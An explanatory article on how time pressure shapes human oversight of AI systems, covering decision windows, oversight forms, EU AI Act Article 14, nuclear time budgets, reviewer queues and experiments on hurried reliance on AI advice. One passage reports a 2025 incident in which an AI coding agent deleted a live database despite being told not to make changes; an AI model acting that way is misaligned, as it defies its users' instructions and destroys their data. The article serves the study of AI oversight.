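# Time pressure and the safe deployment of AI systems

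## What it means to oversee an AI system in time

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. How much they can achieve depends on how long they have. When a child runs into the road, an automated car has perhaps a second to brake, so nobody can check the decision first. Referees can spend a month checking an AI-written mathematical proof, and the delay does almost no harm.

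Latency tolerance is how long a task can wait for an answer or action before the delay itself does serious harm. It is about a second for the brakes and months for the proof. The decision window is the time from the first sign that a decision is needed, or has gone wrong, until nobody can prevent the harm. The two lengths often match, but they can differ. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to clear old files from its servers. The job could wait until next week, so its latency tolerance is long. But once the agent starts deleting the wrong folder, staff may have only a few seconds to stop it, so the decision window is short.

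*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) is a framework by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a person who sees an accident coming but cannot act before it happens has not provided oversight, even if that is their job.

### Five forms of oversight

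People can check an AI system at several points, and each form of oversight makes its own demands on them.

| Form | What a person does | When | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval ("human in the loop") | Examines a proposed action and agrees or refuses | Before each action takes effect | The action does not happen |
| Live supervision ("human on the loop") | Watches the system act, and stops or corrects it | During operation, inside the decision window | The system carries on |
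| Automatic limit | Sets a rule that a machine enforces by blocking, capping or halting actions | Before operation, with later revisions | The rule still applies |
| After-the-fact review | Inspects actions or outputs, then repairs damage or changes the system | After they take effect | Errors stand and may recur |
| Testing before release | Looks for failures under trial conditions | Before the system goes into use | Release waits, or goes ahead on less evidence |

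Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare prior approval to a gate and live supervision to a switch. They start from a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At one level of that scale, the computer acts if a person approves. At the next, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them. If the person is distracted, the action is delayed under prior approval but goes ahead under live supervision. Prior approval is therefore safer only where waiting is harmless. It would be dangerous for emergency braking, for example, because a car waiting for approval would hit the child in front of it.

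One machine can combine several forms of oversight. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which is prior approval. It chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, which is live supervision. In an emergency, it brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver has to influence the braking beforehand by adjusting its sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers. Baum and Laux count such settings as oversight only if people can look at how the system behaves and revise them; otherwise, they are ordinary design choices.

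They also point out that elapsed time does not determine whether a review is "live". Suppose a bank holds an AI system's loan decisions until an officer has read the day's batch. The officer works hours behind the system but can still stop any decision. If the bank had sent the letters that morning, an officer reading the decisions that evening would be reviewing them after the fact, and could only correct errors or improve the next day's decisions. This is one reason adding a delay can be more useful than adding a reviewer.

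### Control before the harm, review after it

The terminology in this field is confused, and *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) tries to clarify it. The paper uses "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's operation, such as programmed limits, a person who approves outputs, or a shutdown procedure. It uses "oversight" in a narrower sense to mean review and accountability, through a governance function, an inspection after the event, or both. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight mostly finds them, arranges repairs, or gives managers a reason to prevent the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering a control.

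Oversight depends on control. For example, an alarm can flag odd behaviour, but a person has to respond and have some control to stop it. Manheim and Homewood treat red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, in the same way. Although it happens early, it counts as oversight because somebody must still turn the findings into a fix or a restriction. Live supervision combines oversight, which is watching the system, with control, which includes pressing the stop button.

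The boundary also depends on how people describe the system. A manager could call a human quality inspector on a factory line an outside overseer of the machines, or part of a larger system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood accept both descriptions. They ask the operator to state which method is in use, which risk it addresses and why it is sufficient, and they do not accept "there is a human in the loop" as an answer.

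The distinction is most useful when harm comes quickly. Even an excellent monthly audit may stop nothing during the month. Manheim and Homewood describe a "speed mismatch" in which harm arrives before an automatic control can respond, or before a person can understand the situation and react. Any time budget for oversight is based on comparing the time until harm with the time needed to respond. Their example of a system far too fast for people is the low-level control of a car's fuel injection. Engineers manage it with programmed limits, which works because they know the engine well and get good feedback from it. Where the surroundings change, or nobody has bounded what a system may do, Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can write limits good enough to prevent failures.

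The weakness of after-the-fact review is that the damage may be impossible to undo. Banks catch some fraud only after a payment has gone through, and can still reverse it. When reversal is impossible, a review may prevent a repeat or warn other firms, but it doesn't help the person already harmed.

Human judgement needs time, but having a long time to review does not guarantee effective oversight. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software. Tests can check these changes, but often even the system's own developers do not understand their effects, so a person watching the changes adds little.

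(Baum and Laux use "human oversight" differently again, for a prepared person who can correct a running system. Everyday usage covers all five forms in the table, and that broad sense suits a comparison of how quickly each can work.)

### What an overseer needs

A useful overseer needs evidence of what the system is doing, time to weigh it, the competence to judge it, the authority to act, and a working way to stop or change the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a similar list for reviewers and warn that without these things approval becomes largely a formality.

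Gaube and colleagues break the evidence part down further. The relevant sign has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. One of their worked examples is software that looks for bleeding in head scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. On their account, a radiologist checking it would need to see the scan as well as the score, spot where the two disagree and know enough to say which is right. The radiologist would then need permission to override the result and a practical way to do it. Time pressure affects each of these steps. Gaube and colleagues note that the time between a warning sign and the failure limits what anyone can do about it, and that a sign that appears together with the failure cannot help prevent it.

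Having time and knowledge does not make up for lacking power over the AI system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case. It followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months while they checked an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 students. The tutors knew the subject well enough to teach it. They read logs of finished conversations and had to comment on at least five a week, with no time limit on each one. But they had very little power over the assistant. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of their feedback before letting it change what students saw, and the team used it to update the model only once. The tutors found the work repetitive, and they remained unsure whether their comments mattered even after the researchers redesigned the interface to help. A study of eight people on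 one course cannot establish a general rule, and this one looked at their experience of the work rather than at how many errors they caught.

An overseer can also have everything on the list and still stop checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. It particularly threatens prior approval, because a person who clicks "approve" on every item is still formally in the loop. Baum and Laux conclude that such a person is not an overseer in any useful sense, and that a well-prepared supervisor who can actually intervene may protect people better. But live supervision involves long stretches of passive watching, and Gaube and colleagues point to research showing that people sustain attention poorly under those conditions. Whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine's advice is an empirical question.

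### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned several of these needs into legal duties. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain listed uses and AI in some regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition, gives the current wording, with amendments up to July 2026.

Under it, a provider (broadly, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market) must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the task must be able to:

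- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, meaning a condition in which waiting does little harm, such as a car stopped at the roadside
- remain aware of automation bias.

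The last item is weaker than it looks, because a person can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it at the end of a long shift. Laux and Ruschemeier observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and that it divides responsibility for dealing with it unevenly between providers and the organisations that use the systems.

Most of Article 14 describes live supervision, but in one case it also requires prior approval. Before an organisation acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match. EU or national law can lift that requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

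Article 14 does not set how quickly an overseer must be able to react or how long a system must leave for a veto. It covers speed only through general requirements that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" and that oversight measures be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A regulator could reasonably argue that a stop button is ineffective if the harm is over before anyone can press it. Baum and Laux's reading supports this argument, since they take Article 14 to require a person who is prepared and positioned to intervene. They contrast it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing"; a perfunctory sign-off could satisfy that article on its wording alone. But an engineer cannot work out from the word "effectively" whether to give the overseer two seconds or twenty.

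Technical standards might eventually supply such figures, and a company that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to comply. In May 2026, the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) listed three AI Act standards available as drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the others were still in preparation.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, and gave the late standards as one of its reasons. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities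 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Article 14 will not apply directly to some products even then. The amendment adds machinery to the products that follow their own safety legislation, and the Commission must add requirements reflecting the AI Act's to the machinery rules by August 2028. In aviation, authorities must take the Act's requirements into account when they adopt rules on AI safety components. People working near an industrial machine may have very little time to prevent an injury, so the most important detail there will have to come from product-safety law.

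For now, the people who build and use these systems must largely work out for themselves which form of oversight fits which time limit. Where none fits, they can instead confine the system to work that can wait for a reviewer, such as proofs and some other research. It is harder to say whether developers could limit their most capable systems to such work when rivals may profit from moving faster.

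## How the time available decides which oversight is possible

To prevent a mistake, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it, all before the decision window closes. This gives a simple time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < decision window

Suppose an AI agent has started deleting the wrong folder and will finish in 40 seconds. A technician takes 15 seconds to see the alert, 30 to work out which job is responsible, 5 to decide to stop it and 10 to do so. This takes 60 seconds in total, so the agent finishes deleting the folder first, even though the technician made no mistake. A better stop button would save at most 10 seconds, and the remaining 50 would still be too long.

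Each form of oversight has a different time limit. Prior approval has to fit within the latency tolerance, and live supervision within the decision window. The deletion job therefore suits prior approval but not live supervision. The opposite is true of a greenhouse controller, which adjusts the vents every minute, so nobody could approve each change. But a bad setting takes hours to kill the plants, so a grower who checks the thermometer at lunchtime can still correct it.

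### Time budgets in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have worked with time budgets for decades. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), a US standard, gave criteria for deciding whether to leave a safety action to an operator, hand it to an automatic system or redesign the plant. The standard is still in force, now as the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).

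*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee et al., 2014) gives the figures from the 1994 edition, which draw on measurements of crews in simulators. Operators get 5 minutes to diagnose a fairly common fault, 10 for an infrequent one and 20 for a rare and serious one. They then get 1, 3 or 5 more minutes, plus a minute for each separate action on the controls. For a single action, the totals are 7, 14 and 26 minutes. Diagnosis accounts for most of each total, and it takes longest for the faults that operators see least. Many failures of a new AI system will be similarly unfamiliar.

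The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Issues* (2007) set a 30-minute threshold for responding to software faults that could disable every copy of a reactor's protection system at once. If the plant would need protective action in under 30 minutes, the designer was to supply an independent automatic backup. If it could go longer without action, the designer could rely on operators, provided that an analysis showed they could do the job and that the fault would not also affect their displays and controls. The commission's staff added that a total failure may not be the worst case. If an emergency cooling system starts only partly while the display shows success, operators may take longer to find the problem than if nothing had started. People who supervise an AI agent mainly through its own progress reports risk the same delay.

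Typical response times can make a time budget look safer than it is. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, describes how the NRC estimates the chance that a crew runs out of time by comparing the distributions of time needed and time available. In one set of experiments, the slowest 5% of responses took up to six times as long as the median. Suppose the median crew needs 10 minutes and has 20. If response times follow a lognormal curve, which generally fits such data best, and the slow crews take six times the median, about 26% of crews will run out of time. If the slow crews take only twice the median, which Chang considers a reasonable bound for long tasks, the figure is 5%. The median time needed and the time available are the same in both cases, so those two numbers alone can't show the difference in risk. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*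 (2024), a conference paper on the same calculation, gives this as a reason for not relying on single-number estimates.

The obvious remedy is to measure how long people take to act. For manual actions during a fire, NRC guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the steps as far as they can. Few organisations that rely on a person to stop an AI agent seem to have timed that person, though doing so would take little effort.

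### From microseconds to weeks

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in software security, expresses the time budget as the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs for the review. If the ratio is below one, a person cannot approve each action, and the operator must either let the machine act within limits or not automate the action at all. A ratio only slightly above one also leaves too little margin, because response times vary so much.

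The table applies the same reasoning to windows of different lengths, on the assumption that the task can wait about as long as the window lasts. Where the two differ, as with the deletion job, the latency tolerance determines whether prior approval is possible.

| Time available | What a person can do in it | Oversight that can still prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Microseconds | Nothing | Testing before release, automatic limits |
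| Seconds | Make one rehearsed move in response to a clear signal | The same, with live supervision as an unreliable extra |
| Minutes | Diagnose a familiar problem and follow a short procedure | Live supervision; prior approval of simple items |
| Hours | Read the evidence, ask a colleague, refuse | Prior approval and live supervision |
| Weeks | Repeat the work or bring in an outside expert | Every form, including several independent reviews |

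After-the-fact review is possible in every row, but the table leaves it out because it comes too late to stop the action.

At microseconds, people can only influence the system beforehand. This is how engineers handle fuel injection, and exchanges use automatic halts for similar reasons.

With only a few seconds, a person can press a button but has very little chance to work out whether pressing it is right. Live supervision then depends on an unmistakable signal and a single practised response. Even so, it can fail, as it has for drivers who had to take over from an automated car at short notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts that watching an agent in real time can catch mistakes early, but notes that people often cannot keep up.

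Computer security involves many decisions of this kind. When attackers try thousands of stolen passwords on a website, or a computer starts sending confidential files to a stranger, the defender cannot wait for people to meet and agree on a response. Ghanem suggests that an accountable person should decide in advance which actions the defensive software may take and how far it may go. The software acts at once within those bounds, and people audit it later. It needs approval for any other action, and may not take that action if there is no time to get approval. The bounds should include only actions that people can reverse soon enough for a mistake to be tolerable.

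With minutes available, people can diagnose a problem, as operators do in the control room of a nuclear plant. With hours, a bank officer can read a batch of loan decisions before the letters go out. With weeks, referees can examine an argument in detail and, more importantly, a second group can try the work again without seeing the first group's conclusion.

### When there is more work than reviewers can check

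A week to review one output is of little use if ten thousand arrive during the week. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the review capacity, meaning the total reviewer time available.

Suppose a company's AI system produces 3,000 outputs a day and each needs 6 minutes of review. That is 300 hours of work a day, but twenty reviewers who can each concentrate for 6 hours a day can do only 120. They can review 40% of the outputs properly and leave the rest, or they can give every output 2.4 minutes. If 2% of the outputs contain an error and a proper review catches 80% of errors, reviewing every output properly would miss 12 of the day's 60 errors, while reviewing a random 40% properly would miss about 41.

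The effect of giving everyone 2.4 minutes is harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance how much a rushed review catches. Some evidence comes from research Naito cites on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Review capacity also has to cover peaks in arrivals, because a backlog can quickly use up the time available for each item. Little's law, a result from queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines), relates the backlog to the wait: in a queue that is stable over the long run, the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. If 200 items arrive each day and an average of 600 are waiting, the average wait is three days. Most reviews would then come too late for items with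 a latency tolerance of one day.

The company with 3,000 outputs a day reviews only 1,200 of them, so its backlog grows by 1,800 a day. After five days the backlog is 9,000, which would take seven and a half days to clear even if the AI system stopped. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Review Queue Is Where the Autonomy Promise Goes to Die* points out that managers can miss this if they only count completed reviews, because a team reviews as many items as it has time for, however long the queue is. It recommends tracking how long the slowest 5% of items wait.

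Waits become long well before a team reaches full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI output as a single queue and use a standard formula:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their mean). With an average review of 6 minutes and c equal to 1, items wait 6 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy half the time. At 90% busy they wait 54 minutes, and at 95% nearly two hours. At 100% the wait grows without limit. An operator who needs prompt reviews therefore has to pay reviewers for some idle time, which is hard to justify in a budget.

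The variation term matters because AI output tends to need either a quick look or extensive repair. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, but 15% of the AI-assisted tasks contain an error that escapes review and comes back as hours of extra work. If a task arrives every two hours, their formula still gives a longer average wait for the team using AI, 42 minutes compared with 33 for the manual team. The result reverses once the manual team is busy more than about three-quarters of the time, because the time saved then matters more than the added variation. These figures are invented, but a company could check its own position by logging how long its reviewers spend on tasks, including repairs.

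One common response is to send reviewers only the uncertain cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that does this, and its queue is stable only if referred cases arrive more slowly than reviewers can clear them. In the company above, the system would have to refer fewer than 40% of outputs. When reviewers are scarce, the system tolerates a higher error rate so that it refers fewer cases. This keeps the queue short, but the safety standard then depends on staffing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that the operator set a maximum load for each reviewer and, when work exceeds it, slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

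Hiring alone may not keep up with a growing review workload. Naito shows that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the workload always overtakes capacity eventually. At 30% growth a year, doubling an otherwise fixed staff delays that point by only 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. The argument applies where anyone can submit work, as with patents, court filings and academic papers, but not to a hospital that uses AI on a caseload it controls. Naito calls the inequality between workload and capacity an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and the assumed growth rate is its weak point because a surge can fade. The Japan Patent Office saw such a surge in December 2025, when it received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. The trade press linked the jump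 to AI-assisted drafting.

### Whether a review is worth the delay

Even when a review fits the time budget and the team has capacity, it may cost more than it saves. A rough test is that review pays if

error probability × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of delay + cost of the reviewer

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error that would cost $1,000,000. A ten-minute review that catches 80% of such errors saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800. If the reviewer's time costs $20, the review is worth doing only when delay costs less than $78 a minute. The total cost of the review is $520 if delay costs $50 a minute and $2,020 if it costs $200 a minute.

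A check that fails the test at ten minutes may still pass if it is shorter. At $200 a minute, a two-minute check that caught half the errors would cost about $404 and save $500. The time budget is the extreme case of the same test, because once the window for an action has closed, further review of that action saves nothing, however little it costs.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar rule for a reviewer who glances at each draft and then decides whether to check it properly. In their model, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds

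cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss per error)

Checking a draft takes reviewer time and delays everything else in the queue, and this delay matters more when the team is busy. In a worked example, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold for checking rises from about an 11% chance of error to about 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of being wrong, which the reviewer would have checked in calmer conditions, now goes through unchecked. Nobody in the model is careless or tired, and each decision is reasonable given the queue, but the team still checks less as its work becomes riskier.

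The cost test can mislead when its numbers are wrong or incomplete. For rare disasters, the probability is largely a guess. If the true chance in the example above is 1 in 5,000, the review is worth $160 instead of $800. Whoever does the calculation may also leave out other people's losses, since a company pays for its own delays while its customers or neighbours may bear most of the harm. Reviewers also sometimes block things that were fine. Gaube and colleagues include the risk of a wrong intervention among the factors that decide whether stepping in is feasible, and a full version of the test would subtract the cost of wrong interventions from the benefit of review.

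### External deadlines and chosen pace

An external deadline is a time limit set by physics, illness or an opponent, which the operator cannot extend. Examples include a child in the road ahead of a car, a bleed in the brain and an attacker inside a network. Other time limits come from a chosen pace, which the operator or its institution has set and could slow. For example, a shop that promises instant refunds could promise them by the next day, and a software company that releases AI-written code every hour could release it once a week.

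When a review would take longer than an external deadline allows, the operator has to use another form of oversight or keep AI out of the task. If the pace is a choice, the operator can also slow down. Calling an action "too fast for human review" leaves out this option. It is fair to ask who a delay would harm, and how badly.

Organisations usually choose how fast they take in work, even when they feel overwhelmed. A patent office can limit how many applications it examines at once, however many people submit. Naito reports that in 2026 a large preprint server, which publishes research papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. Such limits also make honest applicants wait.

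Whether a time limit is external or chosen depends on who is deciding. If a firm's rivals answer customers in a second, the firm may treat one second as an external deadline, because it will lose business by taking longer. A regulator that could slow the whole industry would see that pace as a choice. Answering within a second might greatly increase the firm's profits while making little difference to anyone's safety.

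Latency tolerance, meaning how long a user can wait for an output, depends on the use rather than the model. The same language model could help an emergency dispatcher who needs an answer in seconds, draft a contract that a lawyer will read tomorrow, and look for a proof that can wait for months. A developer therefore cannot certify a model as suitable for human review in general. Ghanem similarly argues that an AI system used for security testing may attack an isolated copy of a company's software within preset bounds, but that a person should approve each attack on the live version. The tool and the skill are the same in both cases, so whether the tester should be autonomous depends on what it is attacking.

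A small change of use can undo a good oversight plan. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that somebody inside can take over in heavy rain. If the owner uses the car to carry unaccompanied children, the plan no longer works, although the software is unchanged. A plan for the car to pull over and wait for instructions may depend on someone noticing, which fails if the car is delivering parcels with nobody on board. Manheim and Homewood want operators to reassess oversight whenever the use changes.

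### Whether stakes, reversibility and checkability matter more

Time may be the wrong factor to consider first when choosing oversight. A bad film recommendation doesn't need review even when there is time for it, and more time doesn't help a reviewer who cannot judge the action. Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much autonomy an action should have: its consequences, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether something independent of the AI system can check it, and whether an attacker can influence it. Ghanem calls reversibility "the single most important criterion". Urgency is not among the conditions for full autonomy. It matters mainly at the middle levels, where an operator chooses between approving each action and setting bounds in advance.

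Ghanem's example is a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had told it not to make changes. The users got their data back because the platform had kept a snapshot. The company behind the tool then separated development work from live data and improved its tools for undoing changes, among other measures.

Nuclear regulation has also moved away from relying on time alone, and can now take into account how likely and how serious a failure is. In 2023 the Commission approved a broader policy on software faults that disable several safety systems at once. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) explains that applicants may now use risk assessments to justify their safeguards, and may in some cases omit the separate automatic backup.

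Which factor matters most depends on the case:

| | People can undo the harm | The harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time for a person to review | Reversibility dominates. Security software can block a suspicious address at once if the block expires after an hour. | Time dominates. Nobody can approve emergency braking, so safety depends on testing and automatic limits. |
| Enough time for a person to review | Stakes dominate. A shop can spot-check its product descriptions, but a firm should review its payroll fully. | Checkability dominates. Engineers may have months to review software for a spacecraft they cannot update after launch, but the months help only if they can find the faults. |

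The time budget already covers much of the objection. The decision window ends when nobody can prevent the harm, so a bank that can recall a payment for a day has a day to catch a fraud. Reversibility therefore gives reviewers more time, although it is rarely complete. Customers shut out of their accounts for an hour, for example, have still lost the hour. An output that is hard to check takes longer to understand, which uses up more of the window and more of the team's capacity. The cost test includes the stakes as the size of the loss, and the stakes also affect how thorough a review has to be.

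In some cases, more time would not help. Chang's method estimates the chance of running out of time separately from the chance that a crew misreads the situation, because a crew with hours to spare can still settle on the wrong diagnosis. An attacker who controls what the reviewer sees can mislead even a reviewer who has plenty of time. A computer can check that a program meets its specification, but somebody has to judge whether the specification is right, which may not become clear until people use the program.

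A short window rules out some forms of oversight, whatever the stakes, but having more time doesn't guarantee that they will work. An operator can reasonably start with time because it is usually the easiest factor to measure and quickly eliminates options. For the remaining options, the operator still needs evidence that reviewers catch errors. One way to get it, which both Ghanem and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommend, is to slip known mistakes into the material they review and count how many they find.

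## How hurry changes people's judgement of machine advice

A reviewer can decide in time and still get the answer wrong because of the rush. People who are short of time look at less evidence and accept a weaker case. If a machine has already recommended an answer, they may also rely on it more, which helps when the machine is right and hurts when it is wrong.

### Trading accuracy for speed

People usually make more mistakes when they make the same kind of decision faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. One example is face matching, where someone judges whether two photographs show the same person. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes earlier experiments in which people did this without software. In one, they were right about 60% of the time when they saw the faces for a fifth of a second, and nearly 90% of the time with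 two seconds or no limit. In another, however, both novices and professional examiners did worse with two seconds than with 30.

The drift-diffusion model is a common mathematical account of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. It describes a person choosing between two answers who takes in evidence a little at a time. Each piece moves a running balance towards one answer or the other. The balance tends to drift towards the right answer, but it fluctuates because the evidence is noisy. When it reaches a threshold on either side, the person gives that answer. Under a deadline people lower the threshold, so they decide sooner, but a short run of misleading evidence is then enough to lead them to the wrong answer.

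If the balance starts in the middle, the chance of a mistake is

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^a)

where e is about 2.718 and a is the threshold, measured as the logarithm of the odds. With a threshold of 3, the person waits until the evidence favours one answer by about 20 to 1, and is wrong about 5% of the time. With a threshold of 1, odds of 2.7 to 1 are enough. The person decides about six times as fast on average, and is wrong 27% of the time.

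A machine's recommendation can act as a head start for one answer. If the head start towards the right answer is z (a negative number when the advice is wrong), the formula becomes

error rate = (e^−(a+z) − e^−2a) / (1 − e^−2a)

Suppose the advice moves the starting point by 0.5, which is a mild leaning. The error rates are then:

| | Careful person (threshold 3) | Hurried person (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|
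| No advice | 5% | 27% |
| Right advice | 3% | 10% |
| Wrong advice | 8% | 54% |

The careful person and the hurried person lean equally towards the machine's advice, but this hardly affects the careful person, who goes on to collect enough evidence to outweigh it. The hurried person gains much more from good advice and loses much more from bad advice.

These numbers are only an illustration. Researchers mostly apply the drift-diffusion model to quick choices between two options, and an official who spends two days on a file does more than gather evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Advice may also change which evidence people look for. But *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar view by starting from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Moving away from that answer takes effort, so a person with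 little time may stop early, and on some accounts this is a sensible trade of accuracy for time.

### Experiments with AI advice and a clock

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a course from facts such as their absences and past failures. After some training, participants saw an AI prediction with each case and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to answer. The researchers planted eight errors by reversing correct AI predictions in cases where participants should have known enough to object. People rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Participants had reason to trust the AI too much, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate when only 58% of its predictions in the test were right.

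In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens. Participants had to work out the best medicine from each alien's symptoms and its own treatment rules, all of which were shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

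In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw no timer, while others saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, which they could overrun. Some got the AI's recommendation at the start, and others got it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. In the accuracy scores below, a second-best medicine counts as half right. "Flawed" advice means second-best or wrong recommendations.

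| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy with advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy with advice after own answer | 79% | 76% |
| Flawed advice followed, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Flawed advice followed, advice after own answer | 36% | 44% |

Advice given at the start raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for people without a timer and by 23 for people with one. People with the timer also followed far more of the flawed advice. This is roughly the pattern in the drift-diffusion example. An operator therefore should not rely on average accuracy to check whether reviewers are coping. The small fall from 77% to 74% hides a large drop in people's ability to catch the AI's mistakes, which is the reason for having reviewers.

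Most of these participants were lay people playing a game. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) tested 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, on a task from their normal work. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, which helps a laboratory decide whether a sample is good enough for genetic testing. They assessed 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate beside each one. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

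The countdown made the pathologists lean more on the AI. In a statistical model of their final answers, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The AI still reduced their error on average, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted the cases in which wrong advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. A judgement was correct if it put the sample on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum that one kind of DNA sequencing needs. There were 19 such cases among 280 answers with the countdown and 19 among 280 without it (about 7% each), so hurry did not make this kind of automation bias more common. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 points instead of 19, and the researchers conclude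 that hurry makes automation bias more severe. But 38 cases are too few to support that conclusion. If the cases are treated as independent, the gap is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

A ten-second countdown is also an unusual kind of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many specimens to examine. Long queues cause other problems, such as alert fatigue in hospitals and approval fatigue among people who supervise AI agents. Military staff may face automation bias and a deadline at the same time.

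Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. They measured reliance as the share of steps that AI saved, based on an estimate of how many each developer would have needed without it. A job that takes ten steps alone and six with AI scores 0.4. The average was 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group. Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well, though some with high scores understood it well because they had used the AI to learn about an unfamiliar task.

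The study is better evidence for its reliance score than for the effect of hurry. The team chose time pressure because earlier research had linked it to reliance, and took the expected difference as a sign that the score worked. Two other measures, the fraction of AI code retained and the developers' own reports of mental effort, showed no significant difference. The study also varied the time for the whole job, so it can't show how much checking the developers would have done if only the checking time had changed.

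### What happened when patent examiners got fewer hours

The patent research that Naito cites followed examiners doing their normal jobs for years. It shows what happens to a careful review when an institution cuts the time for it, but it cannot show whether hurry makes people defer to a machine, because the examiners had no AI advice.

For *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) collected data on 1.4 million US applications and about 9,000 examiners. The US patent office cuts an examiner's hours per application by 10 to 15% at each promotion through the government pay grades. An examiner at grade GS-7 had 45.1 hours to review an artificial intelligence invention, while one at GS-14 had 23.4. For simple tools, the figures were 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

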